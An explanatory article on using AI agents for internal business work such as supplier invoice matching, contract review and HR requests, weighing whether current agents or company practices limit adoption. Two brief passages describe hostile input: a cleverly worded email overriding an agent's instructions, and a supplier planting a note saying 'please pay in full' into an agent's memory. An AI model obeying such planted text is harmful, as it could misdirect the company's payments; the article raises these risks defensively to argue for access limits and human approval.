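# Automating internal business processes with AI agents: which tasks are safe now and what limits adoption

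## What it means for an AI agent to run an internal business process

An internal business process is a sequence of tasks that a company repeats to keep itself running, such as paying suppliers, closing the monthly accounts, answering staff questions about leave or giving a new employee access to the right systems. Its direct users are the company's own staff, whereas a customer-facing process, such as a refund or a support call, serves someone outside the company. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a connection to the accounting program, to carry out a task of several steps, choosing each next action itself. An agent runs a process to the extent that it takes over the steps staff used to perform.

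A task is a single step, such as checking a price. A case is one run of the process, such as one invoice. Large companies handle many cases. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a public data set from a paint and coatings multinational based in the Netherlands, covers 251,734 of them, each a single line on a purchase order. It records nearly 1.6 million events of 42 kinds, carried out by 607 people and 20 automated accounts, so part of the process was already automated.

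Companies often try agents on internal work first. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems during 2025. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and external customers of 40%. The teams explained that mistakes inside the company do less harm and that someone who knows the work is nearby to catch them. This is only partly true of paying suppliers, because the user is an accounts clerk but an error can still send money to the wrong firm.

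### One invoice, from mailbox to ledger

Suppose a company orders 40 office chairs at $150 each. Only 38 arrive, and the warehouse records that number on the delivery note. The supplier then emails a PDF invoice for all 40, totaling $6,000.

A clerk in accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers, opens the email and checks that the attachment is an invoice. The clerk types the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the lines and the total into the accounting system, then does a three-way match, which means comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for US government agencies from the audit office of Congress, lists what the comparison must cover: the identity and quality of the goods, the price per unit, and the quantities ordered, received and billed.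 Here the price matches but the quantity does not, so the clerk has to find out whether two chairs are still on their way or the warehouse miscounted, and perhaps ask the supplier for a corrected bill.

Someone in the department that ordered the chairs then approves the invoice, and a different person authorises the payment. GAO keeps these two acts apart, and the federal official who authorises a payment can be personally liable for it. The bank transfer follows, and a bookkeeping entry records the expense and the money spent. (Many companies book the debt earlier, on accepting the invoice, and clear it when they pay.)

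Many invoices do not follow this route. In the *BPI Challenge 2019* data, some purchases have no delivery record, so staff compare the invoice only with the order. Some invoices arrive before the goods, and the system blocks them until the goods arrive. One order line for a year's rent produces twelve receipts and twelve invoices, and a line for logistics services may produce hundreds.

### What fixed software does, and what an agent adds

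Part of this needs no AI. In *Record vendor invoice and match against received quantity*, Microsoft tells users of its accounting software to turn on three-way matching and require approval for any discrepancy. Once the figures are in the system and the invoice line is linked to the right order line, ordinary software can detect the difference between 40 and 38 with simple arithmetic.

Entering the figures is harder, and many companies turned to robotic process automation (RPA) to do it. RPA is older software that follows a fixed script in other programs, clicking and typing as a clerk would. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) explains that RPA suits repetitive tasks for which people can foresee and script every scenario. Many unscripted scenarios can arise in an invoice process.

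| Step | What an RPA script does | Where it fails | What an agent can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Opens each email and saves the PDF | The PDF is a reminder or a quotation | Sorts documents by their content |
| Reading the fields | Copies values from known places on the page | A new supplier uses a new layout | Reads layouts that nobody prepared for |
| Matching | Looks up the order number and compares amounts | The number is missing, or one invoice covers several orders | Searches for the likely order by supplier, goods and date |
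| Mismatch | Puts the case in a queue for staff | The script cannot look for the cause | Searches emails and delivery records, and drafts a question to the warehouse |
| Approval | Forwards the invoice to the manager named in a rule | That manager has left | Suggests another approver and summarises the case |
| Payment | Enters the approved amount | The bank's screen changes, or no confirmation arrives | Checks whether the payment went through before trying again |
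| Bookkeeping entry | Uses the account code on file for the supplier | The supplier sells several kinds of goods | Suggests a code from the description and past entries |

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) describes a large company that installed robotic process automation (RPA) for a single invoice process. The vendor contract cost $150,000 and outside consultants cost another $100,000. Three full-time staff worked on connecting the bot to existing systems, and it took more than a year to go live. The bot was right 60% of the time at first, and six more months of work raised that to 95%. Five people working with the bot could then do what had taken 20, but two full-time staff had to monitor it because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. RPA scripts like this can break when a button moves or a form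 field is renamed.

An agent copes better with that sort of change. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes one that watches a mailbox, extracts the data from each PDF, looks for the supplier in the company's records and drafts the invoice entry line by line. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and a human supervisor steps in. The agent finds its way through the program by reading the captions and tooltips on the screen instead of following hard-coded steps, and when the program rejects an entry, it can use the error message to try a correction. Microsoft scheduled a preview for January 2026 in which the agent finds the matching order even if the invoice doesn't refer to it, but the overview still lists order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported. Based on the overview, the agent would enter the chair invoice into the system, but the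 clerk would still have to deal with the two missing chairs.

Where nothing changes, a script may well be a better choice than an agent. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared an RPA script with an agent at fetching the scan reports of 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, in two rounds a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the documents and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The portal was stable, so the script's main weakness hardly mattered, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model well behind today's best. A stronger model would probably close the gap in accuracy, but the gap in speed and cost seems more likely to last because a script does not have to call a model at every step.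 Language models' advantage in reading documents is also uneven. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) found simple text patterns about as accurate as a language model at picking out addresses, email addresses and phone numbers.

In practice companies mix scripts and agents, and much of what they call an agent is a script that uses a language model for the steps that are hard to script. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many RPA platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an agent. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance and let the agent decide how to proceed only within each task.

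### The parts of a deployed agent

The model is only one part of what a company installs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and limits, the tools, and the environment it runs in. A slightly finer division is useful for office work.

The model interprets the invoice and selects the next action. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, set out which documents to handle and when to stop, for example at any invoice above $5,000. Tools are the functions it can call, such as searching the orders, creating a draft or sending an email. Access rights determine which records those tools can reach and change, and they are a more reliable limit than instructions. A model can misread an instruction never to pay an invoice, or a cleverly worded email might override it. If the agent's account has no right to make payments, no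 payment goes out, whatever the model produces. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent with its own user identity and permissions that an administrator sets. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues instead gave its agent the same rights as the employee using it.

Memory is whatever the surrounding software stores and returns to the model. The warehouse may take three days to answer the question about the chairs, and the agent then has to resume the case where it left off. Memory can also hold notes across cases, such as that one supplier always bills freight separately. The log records every action so that staff can find out who changed an entry and why. The last part is the human review point, where a case waits for a person.

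### Four degrees of delegation

Where that point lies depends on the company's oversight policy, the rule for which cases or actions a person must check before they take effect. Researchers drew up scales for this long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role, from "operator" to "observer". Four levels are enough for the chair invoice.

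At the lowest level, the agent reads and reports. It compares the three documents and notes that the invoice bills for two more chairs than the warehouse received. It changes nothing, and the clerk does the rest.

The agent can instead draft an invoice entry with the quantity flagged and an email asking the supplier for a correction. The clerk edits both, then posts the entry and sends the email. Microsoft's agent works at this level and, according to Microsoft, never posts an invoice without human approval.

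At the next level of autonomy, the agent proposes an action for approval. For example, it prepares a payment of $5,700 for the 38 chairs, and an authorised person releases it with a single click. This saves time because the reviewer only judges the work instead of finishing it, but it also makes it easy to click without looking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at this level.

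Finally, the agent can act alone. It pays the $5,700, asks the supplier for a credit note and makes the bookkeeping entry, and staff can check the log afterwards. Companies already allow this for small matters. At Workato, which sells automation software, an agent resets employees' passwords on its own, from opening the ticket to closing it, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a design in which separate agents capture invoices, validate them, spot duplicates and execute payments. But in a survey of more than 600 technology decision-makers that Workato commissioned, fewer than one in ten trusted AI to handle core business processes autonomously.

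A company can set an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. Anthropic lets users of its products mark each kind as always allowed, in need of approval or blocked. The agent handling the chair invoice could search the orders on its own, draft the email and propose the payment, but be unable to change a supplier's bank details. How much autonomy to allow for each action depends on how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it and how much of a clerk's time the checks would take. For now, most companies keep people closely involved. In 68% of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

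### Can it, can it reliably, and is it worth it

People who disagree about whether agents can run a process like this are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether an agent can do the task at all, which a single good demonstration can show. Others are asking whether it can do the task reliably enough. Reliability here means the share of cases that end correctly after any human review, so a mediocre agent whose work is checked by a careful clerk may be reliable but expensive.

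*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated three-way match that shows the difference between the two. Ten of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, completed it. Six of those ten failed when a correction to the delivery record arrived partway through. Each model had one attempt under each condition, so chance may explain some of the failures, and the test did not include the leading commercial models. Still, a company that saw only the first run would have misjudged most of the models that passed it.

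Even when the technology works, it may not be worth the trouble of installing. The company that Wornow and colleagues studied used RPA to reduce the number of people needed for a process from 20 to five, but it declined to extend RPA to any other process because getting the first one running had been too painful.

Agents had not spread far through companies' daily operations as of the last broad surveys. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 38% of organisations were piloting agents and 11% were using them in production. One view is that agents are already good enough for much internal work and companies have deployed too few of them; Workato's chief information officer told CIO Dive that most technology leaders have bought AI subscriptions and are now wondering what to do with them. Another is that agents are not yet good enough, which fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that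 reliability is the main difficulty for agent developers. Deloitte argues that the main obstacle is how companies organise work, because they add agents to processes built around human staff without rethinking how the work should be done.

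## The view that current agents could already do much internal work

The people who argue most firmly that companies use too few AI agents tend to work for firms that sell them. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's product head, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people get out of them day to day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar argument before her, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

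OpenAI calls the gap a "capability overhang", but its publications define the term differently. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the distance between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same month, defines it as the distance between what AI can do and the value that people and businesses get from it. George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) applies the term to the distance between those who use the tools well and everybody else. A company could use everything the tools can do and still get little value from them, or use them better than all its competitors while using only a fraction of what they can do.

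The usage definition is the easiest to quantify. OpenAI found that among people on the same paid ChatGPT plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, because it does not measure how much the tools could do. It shows how much usage varies between people, with the heaviest users standing in for the limit of the technology.

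Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by Willison (2026), thinks people talk of a gap to avoid saying that the product lacks a clear market. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, called the warning partly advertising and objected that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. Both criticisms seem fair, but a seller can still be right about its product, so the argument is worth considering in its strongest form.

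### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts with the individual steps in checking the chair invoice, each of which a current model can do. People already give agents much larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex, an agent that OpenAI first sold for programming and now also sells for office work. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual users in its sample had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. That figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them successfully. On quality, OpenAI cites its own GDPval benchmark, where GPT-5.2, a model it has since replaced, did about 70% of the tasks as well as industry experts.

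Internal work is also repetitive, and companies have written much of it down. IBM's human resources department has about 7,000 pages of policy that software can search. Staff can turn a written procedure into instructions for an agent, and OpenAI's products let them save such instructions as a "skill" for colleagues to reuse. But the written record is incomplete. *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a monthly close in which the actual spending is in one system, the purchase orders are in another, and the reason for a difference is somewhere in a message thread. An agent may find the reason if it can read the messages, but a better model won't help if it lacks that access.

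Errors also tend to do less harm inside a company, as the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed pointed out. A draft can wait in a queue until a clerk looks at it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer reaches the customer at once. The argument depends heavily on this point, because it means agents don't have to be very reliable to be useful. An agent that drafts 90 out of 100 invoice entries correctly can still save a clerk time, provided the clerk can spot the other ten without redoing all 100. That is easier when the agent leaves a field blank than when it fills in a plausible wrong number.

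Companies with access to the same models use them very differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers people who used either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks. Fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with company accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, it should be similar wherever the same model is available. They think the difference comes from access to files, management expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output.

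This view suggests that the obstacles are on the customer's side, either because people do not know what agents can do or because nobody has spent the time to connect them. There is some evidence for both explanations. *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that 19% of people who used a paid company ChatGPT account every month had never tried its data analysis. Connecting an agent can also take little engineering. VentureBeat reported that two engineers, using tools that OpenAI also sells to outside developers, built an internal agent that answers questions about company data for 4,000 OpenAI employees.

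The weakest step in the argument is inferring from unequal use that some firms are leaving the agents' abilities unused. A law firm and a software company can buy the same model but have very different amounts of work that it does well. OpenAI's employees are also an unusual comparison group because, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, they know the models well, have no usage limits and constantly swap tips.

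OpenAI's history counts against the idea that lack of awareness was the main obstacle. Codex came out in April 2025, but through August it accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's AI use, measured by volume of text. Engineers had moved most of their use to Codex by December. The legal, finance and recruiting departments followed only around April 2026, three months after OpenAI told the world's governments about the capability overhang. OpenAI says adoption grew as Codex became more capable. Hardly anyone at the company can have been unaware of agents, yet office staff switched only after the agents had improved. This suggests that the tools' limitations were still part of the problem in 2025, at least outside programming, and that the argument that agents can already do much internal work has become much stronger since then.

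OpenAI's executives do not all give the same diagnosis either. In OpenAI's *How enterprises are scaling AI from curiosity to compounding impact* (2026), a regional director describes the gap as a leadership challenge, not a technical one. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* that Friar said after the January 2026 Davos meeting that finance chiefs already believe in AI, and that deployment depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems. Cleaning up data and replacing old systems is slow and expensive, so if she is right, telling companies about agents will not achieve much by itself.

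### Today's agents, future training and jobs

The claim so far has been that agents on sale today would be good enough once connected to a company's data and software. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, made a different claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025). They argued that existing training methods would be enough to automate white-collar work within about five years, even without better algorithms, as long as developers had enough data on each job. Bricken conceded that developers might have to teach the model every task individually. Douglas thought this would still be well worth the money because companies spend so much on salaries for that work. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed the claim in the same conversation.

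Douglas had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a reliable signal of success, which programming provides because code either passes its tests or fails them. That is partly why agents became good at programming first. For other jobs, Douglas imagined that models could first learn from recordings of people's screens, then practise long tasks with results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up. Some accounting work might suit this approach, since a bank reconciliation either balances or does not. A signal for whether an employee's grievance was answered well is harder to identify.

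This forecast is about models that developers had yet to train, so it doesn't support the claim about agents already on sale. If anything, it counts against that claim, because nobody would need to collect data on every job if existing models could already do the work. Likewise, a company that gets an invoice agent running has learned little about whether training could produce an automated tax adviser. Bricken also made the more modest claim, telling Patel that people were leaving "a lot of low-hanging fruit" because they didn't write a full prompt, give a few examples or connect the right tools. Someone could accept this remark about how people used the models of May 2025 and still reject the five-year forecast.

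Whether jobs would disappear is a separate question. Douglas imagined a bad decade in which people have lost office jobs to AI but robots are not yet good enough to make goods cheap and plentiful. Patel replied that wages might rise, since human labour would complement something enormously valuable. The outcome depends largely on how much more work a company wants done once the work gets cheaper, and on which steps still need a person. The company that Wornow and colleagues studied needed far fewer people for its invoice process even with old-fashioned RPA. OpenAI's finance team, described below, stayed the same size and handled more contracts. In a field experiment cited by Johnston and colleagues, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, but the researchers found little evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed.

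### What the usage figures measure

OpenAI's most detailed evidence on how companies differ is in *Enterprise signals*, which it announced in August 2026 in *From assistance to execution*. Each month, OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, so this measures how much text the models generate for each active user. OpenAI calls the top 10% of customers "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms".

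| Measure | Frontier firms | Typical firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per active user, January 2026 | 2.6 times the typical level | 1 |
| Output tokens per active user, June 2026 | 8.3 times the typical level | 1 |
| Active users who use plugins in a given week | 21% | 9% |
| Active users who use skills in a given week | 19% | 3% |

Plugins connect an agent to a company's data and tools and can include instructions for a particular kind of work. Agent use is also growing outside engineering. From February 2026, the number of people using Codex each week at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, against fivefold in engineering. Legal departments could still have fewer users than engineering, however, if they started with almost none.

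Ranking companies by usage guarantees some gap between the top and the middle. If 100 companies were equally good at using AI but their usage varied with their current projects, the ten busiest in any month would still be well above the middle, and the next month it might be a different ten. OpenAI redoes the ranking each month, so the figures do not track one fixed group of leaders moving further ahead.

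Ranking alone does not explain why the gap tripled in five months. The most likely cause is Codex, because an agent working through a long task generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question. By June, Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output at business customers. Coding and the operation of systems and agents made up nearly three-quarters of agentic messages. The gap between frontier and typical firms was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. A company that moved its programmers from chat to Codex would rise sharply in the ranking even if it still handled invoices and other internal work the same way.

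More text also doesn't mean more value. An agent that searches the wrong folders for an hour and then gives up generates far more text than one that finds the missing purchase order on its first search and leaves the clerk a two-line note. OpenAI itself says that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, and Friar wrote two days before the announcement that using more tokens "doesn't tell you much". OpenAI also sells the product, so it has an obvious interest in persuading customers that they have fallen behind and should use more of it.

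*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, linked usage to company accounts. It found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for those without. Among the adopters, revenue per employee had no meaningful association with output tokens per employee after controlling for other characteristics. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, concluded that this left the return on investment unproven. That is correct, but the result isn't evidence of a poor return either. The revenue figures come from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, as Fortune clarified after publication, so they could not show an effect in either direction. OpenAI employs three of the paper's five authors and paid the other two, both academics,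 as contractors.

The plugin figures are more relevant to internal processes, because an agent can do little with an invoice if it cannot reach the accounting system. They also show that plugin use is still at an early stage. Even in the top tenth of companies by usage, about four in five active users did not use a plugin in a given week. *Enterprise signals* says office work lagged behind programming because many office tasks come with little context, are hard to specify and have no clear test of whether the result is right. It does not attribute the lag to ignorance.

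### OpenAI's finance team

A few companies have described what their agents do inside a process, which usage data cannot show. OpenAI (2025) describes how its finance team handles signed customer contracts. Staff used to read each contract line by line and retype its start date, billing terms and renewal clauses into a spreadsheet. In less than six months, the number of contracts rose from hundreds a month to more than a thousand, and the team hired only one extra person.

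OpenAI built an agent that reads contracts from PDFs, scans and phone photos of pages with handwritten changes. It retrieves the relevant passages, turns them into rows of data and flags unusual terms, giving its reasoning and a reference for each. The agent runs overnight, and in the morning a finance expert reviews the rows and confirms how to account for the contract under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers. OpenAI says review time fell by half, and by May 2026 it was reporting that a team of the same size was handling five times as many contracts (OpenAI, 2026).

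In *OpenAI Shows Off Contract Review Agent* (2025), Artificial Lawyer was not very impressed and remarked that someone skilled with language models could already have built such an agent inside a company's own legal team. This criticism supports the argument that existing ability is going unused, because it means the agent did not depend on a secret model. Today's models are also considerably stronger than those of September 2025.

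The monthly close is less far along. Friar wants a "zero-day close", in which the accounts are always up to date and no one has to reconstruct the month after it ends. In her design, AI matches spending plans against the ledger, purchase orders and transactions, drafts an explanation of each difference and flags the exceptions. Finance staff check the numbers and sign off, and they must authorise any change to an approved forecast. In August 2026 Friar wrote that the company was still building towards this. One part of it works already. Kyle Kober, a finance director at OpenAI, told CFO Dive that he and his colleagues had used Codex to cut the analysis of computing costs from about five days to about five hours. In May, OpenAI and the consultancy PwC were still building an agent for purchasing.

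These examples support the view in a limited form. Agents do the gathering, matching and drafting, and people make the decisions that go into the accounts. Friar advises other finance chiefs to ask what a workflow costs once they include review and rework, and whether the result was good enough to use. OpenAI reports time saved and volume handled for its own workflows but no error rates, so outsiders cannot yet answer those questions about her department. The company has also not finished automating its close, even though it has some of the world's best AI engineers, unlimited use of its own models and a finance chief who champions the project.

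### IBM's AskHR

IBM has been doing this for longer. Its AskHR assistant handles employees' questions and requests about pay, leave and careers. According to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, a language model classifies each message, sends it to the right area, such as benefits or payroll, and either writes an answer or starts one of about 80 automated tasks. An employee can ask for a payslip, a holiday or a letter confirming their job. A manager can start a transfer or enter a pay change. The manager still decides who should move or earn more, and human advisers take the complicated cases.

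In IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, Nickle LaMoreaux, the company's head of human resources, says employees ignored AskHR when it launched as a chatbot in 2017 because they could still phone, email or visit HR in person. In 2018, IBM shut the HR phone line and email address and withdrew personal HR support from 21,000 first-line managers, nearly overnight. AskHR's net promoter score, a measure of user satisfaction that runs from −100 to +100, fell to −35 but has since risen to +74.

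In 2024 IBM's AskHR handled 11.5 million interactions, and 94% of them never went to a human specialist. IBM calls those cases "contained", which does not mean they were answered correctly. An employee who believes a wrong answer about parental leave counts as contained, and so does one who gives up. The figures also provide little evidence about agents, because IBM added its agent platform only in 2025. Most of what AskHR achieved up to then came from an older kind of chatbot, fixed automations and years of refinement. This arguably helps the case that companies could automate much more than they do, since IBM got that far with weaker technology.

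However, IBM simplified its processes before automating them. Its rule was "eliminate, simplify, automate". Anyone proposing automation first had to show why the process should exist and then make it as simple as possible. The HR department had a separate leave policy for employees competing in the Olympic Games. It scrapped that policy and merged more than 25 types of leave into one, which left AskHR with far fewer rules it could misapply.

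## The view that the agents themselves are still the limit

IBM could shorten the list of rules that AskHR had to follow, but much of what an experienced employee knows isn't on any list. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who disputed Douglas and Bricken's forecast, thinks this is a large part of why companies have automated so little office work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that it is hard to get ordinary, human-like work out of a language model because the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it. He rejected the idea that Fortune 500 companies hold back because their managers are "too stodgy".

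His evidence came from his own small business, where he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools on top of language models. He asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he scored the models five out of ten. He still hired a person for the transcripts. His human editors had noticed many small things for themselves, such as what the audience liked, and had become very good. A model could pick up his style after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost that style by the next session.

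AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means getting better at a job through practice and correction, and staying better. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed once customers are using it. What a user tells it is in its context, the text it is working from at that moment, which is lost when the session ends unless other software saves it. Users can save notes for the next session, but Patel doesn't think any notes would be good enough. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away after one failed attempt and writing down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

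Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, whereas Bricken thought white-collar work could be automated within five years even without further progress. Patel's estimate is about jobs, and he expected models to take over many individual tasks. His estimate is compatible with a lot of internal automation, because a company could automate all its invoice entry and keep every clerk to deal with disputes. It also applies to the models of that month, and today's are far stronger.

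### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

People who think agents are already good enough often say they are little used because new technology takes time to spread. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called this "cope", an excuse that hides what the models cannot do. He cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled, experienced immigrants find a place in a new economy almost at once. Patel argued that a truly human-like AI should fit in even more easily, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Companies hire people all the time even though hiring is risky, and running another copy of a model they had already vetted would be less so. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. By Patel's count, the AI developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller, which he took as proof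 that their models were nowhere near as capable as those workers.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks current models match human employees. When Patel put it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei said they don't, but he still thought the delay in adoption was real. A developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, very easily, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and someone has to justify the cost and plan how to roll it out to thousands of developers. Capability alone can't explain such a difference, as Johnston and colleagues argued about Codex. But the delay Amodei described was only months long, too short to explain why a company would leave an easy task unautomated for years.

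The comparison with newcomers also leaves out how much companies have already arranged for people. A new accounts clerk gets a login, a manager and a defined job. An agent that can match invoices but can't phone the warehouse doesn't fit that job, so someone has to divide the work differently. A fully capable agent would fit, as Patel could answer, but then his argument only rules out replacing the whole clerk. An agent that falls short of that might still be able to do half of the clerk's tasks.

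Anthropic's revenue is also weak evidence about whether the agents are still the limit. Amodei said it had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growth like that could come from better models or from companies catching up with what the models could already do.

### The supplier that splits deliveries

Patel's other premise, that office work requires learning on the job, is easier to test on a particular case. In the chair example, the supplier billed for 40 chairs, 38 arrived, and the agent drafted an email asking for a correction. Suppose the clerk deletes the draft because she knows this supplier always sends large orders in two loads and bills for everything with the first, so the other two chairs will come next week. A new clerk would probably learn this after two or three invoices, but an agent with no memory would draft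 the same unnecessary email every time.

The company can tell the agent in one sentence to wait ten days before querying a shortfall from this supplier, because the supplier splits deliveries. It can put that instruction in several places.

| Where the agent finds the fact | How it gets there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | An administrator adds a line | The list grows until the agent misses or misapplies some lines |
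| A note on the supplier's record | The clerk writes it, and software loads it with each invoice from that supplier | Nobody removes it when the supplier changes its habits |
| Saved corrections | Software keeps the deleted draft and what the clerk did instead | The agent copies the action in a case where the reason does not apply |
| A reusable skill | Staff write a procedure for split deliveries | Someone still has to say which suppliers it covers |
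| Past delivery records | The warehouse has already entered them | The agent has to look, and the warehouse must have recorded both loads |

The delivery records are the most interesting of these because nobody has to teach the agent what they show. If its instructions say to check a supplier's earlier orders before querying a shortfall, it may find that the last eight each came in two loads. Amodei made a similar point about programming, saying that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code and learn much of what would take a new employee months. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusual kind of external memory and that he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Accounts payable has something like it, since orders, deliveries and payments all stay on file, but the reasons for exceptions often don't, which was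 the difficulty in Friar's monthly close.

Someone also has to notice the pattern. The clerk could write a note, but that takes a minute and deleting the draft takes a few seconds, so on a busy day she may just keep deleting. The company could instead have the agent review each week's rejected drafts and suggest notes for a person to approve. That works only if the corrections show why the drafts were rejected. From a deleted email, the agent can't tell whether the supplier splits deliveries, the clerk phoned instead, or the missing chairs had turned up that morning. A person needs to approve the notes because otherwise a supplier could write "we always split deliveries, please pay in full" and its claim might become a rule.

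Now suppose the team has saved 300 notes. One company rule is to dispute every shortfall within five days, but the note on the chair supplier is to wait ten. After a load went missing in March, another clerk added that nobody should wait for this supplier at all. In a single list, 300 notes make 44,850 pairs that might conflict, too many for anyone to check. If the company files the notes by supplier, with five for each of 60 suppliers, there are 600 pairs to check, plus any conflicts with the general rules. The company can also decide which rules take priority and require each note to have a date, an author and a reason.

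The reason for a decision is the part most easily lost. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the automatic summary of their session left out why they had made it. The clerk who remembers the missing load can judge whether it still matters, but an agent that finds only "do not wait" in its notes can't. If the supplier has since changed warehouses, the note may be wrong.

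For facts like these, written memory seems good enough if someone maintains it, but it is less promising for knowledge that people can't easily put into words. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026), from the venture capital firm a16z, similarly argues that context is sufficient where the answer already exists somewhere, but perhaps not where knowledge is "too tacit to express in language". An experienced clerk may be able to tell which supplier will tolerate a late payment, or which manager approves invoices without reading them, but not explain how. Most invoices don't need that kind of judgement, but Patel's example, video editing, needs a lot of it, so it may make the problem look bigger than it is for routine internal work.

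### The replies to Patel

Several of Patel's critics think better engineering would work around the problem. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context plus memory can replace changes to the model's weights for most practical purposes, though its proposed training method is an untested sketch. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, called continual learning as Patel presents it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and expected better context management to help. Patel's experience suggests one easy improvement. If a model writes better after seeing four paragraphs he has corrected, he could save a few dozen such corrections and load them at the start of every session.

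A company could also train the model further. An AI supplier might adapt a general model to accounting, then to one country's tax rules, then to a single large customer. This has not been very attractive while each new general model soon overtakes the specialised version of the last one. It would become more worthwhile if progress slowed, which is the scenario behind Patel's 25% estimate. He objects that people are valuable because nobody has to build "schleppy training loops", meaning tedious custom training, for every small part of their job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that it wouldn't be worth doing for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then again for the laboratory's next small task. The same applies to one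 supplier's deliveries, but the objection is weaker where a large company handles hundreds of thousands of similar cases.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments that fairly simple extra training would probably solve the podcast tasks, but that nobody sold it as an easy-to-use feature. He agreed with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work would need further AI progress, but he thought that on most useful tasks the models of 2025 were held back more by getting confused or being poor agents than by their inability to learn. Amodei said in February 2026 that another obstacle was that models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter.

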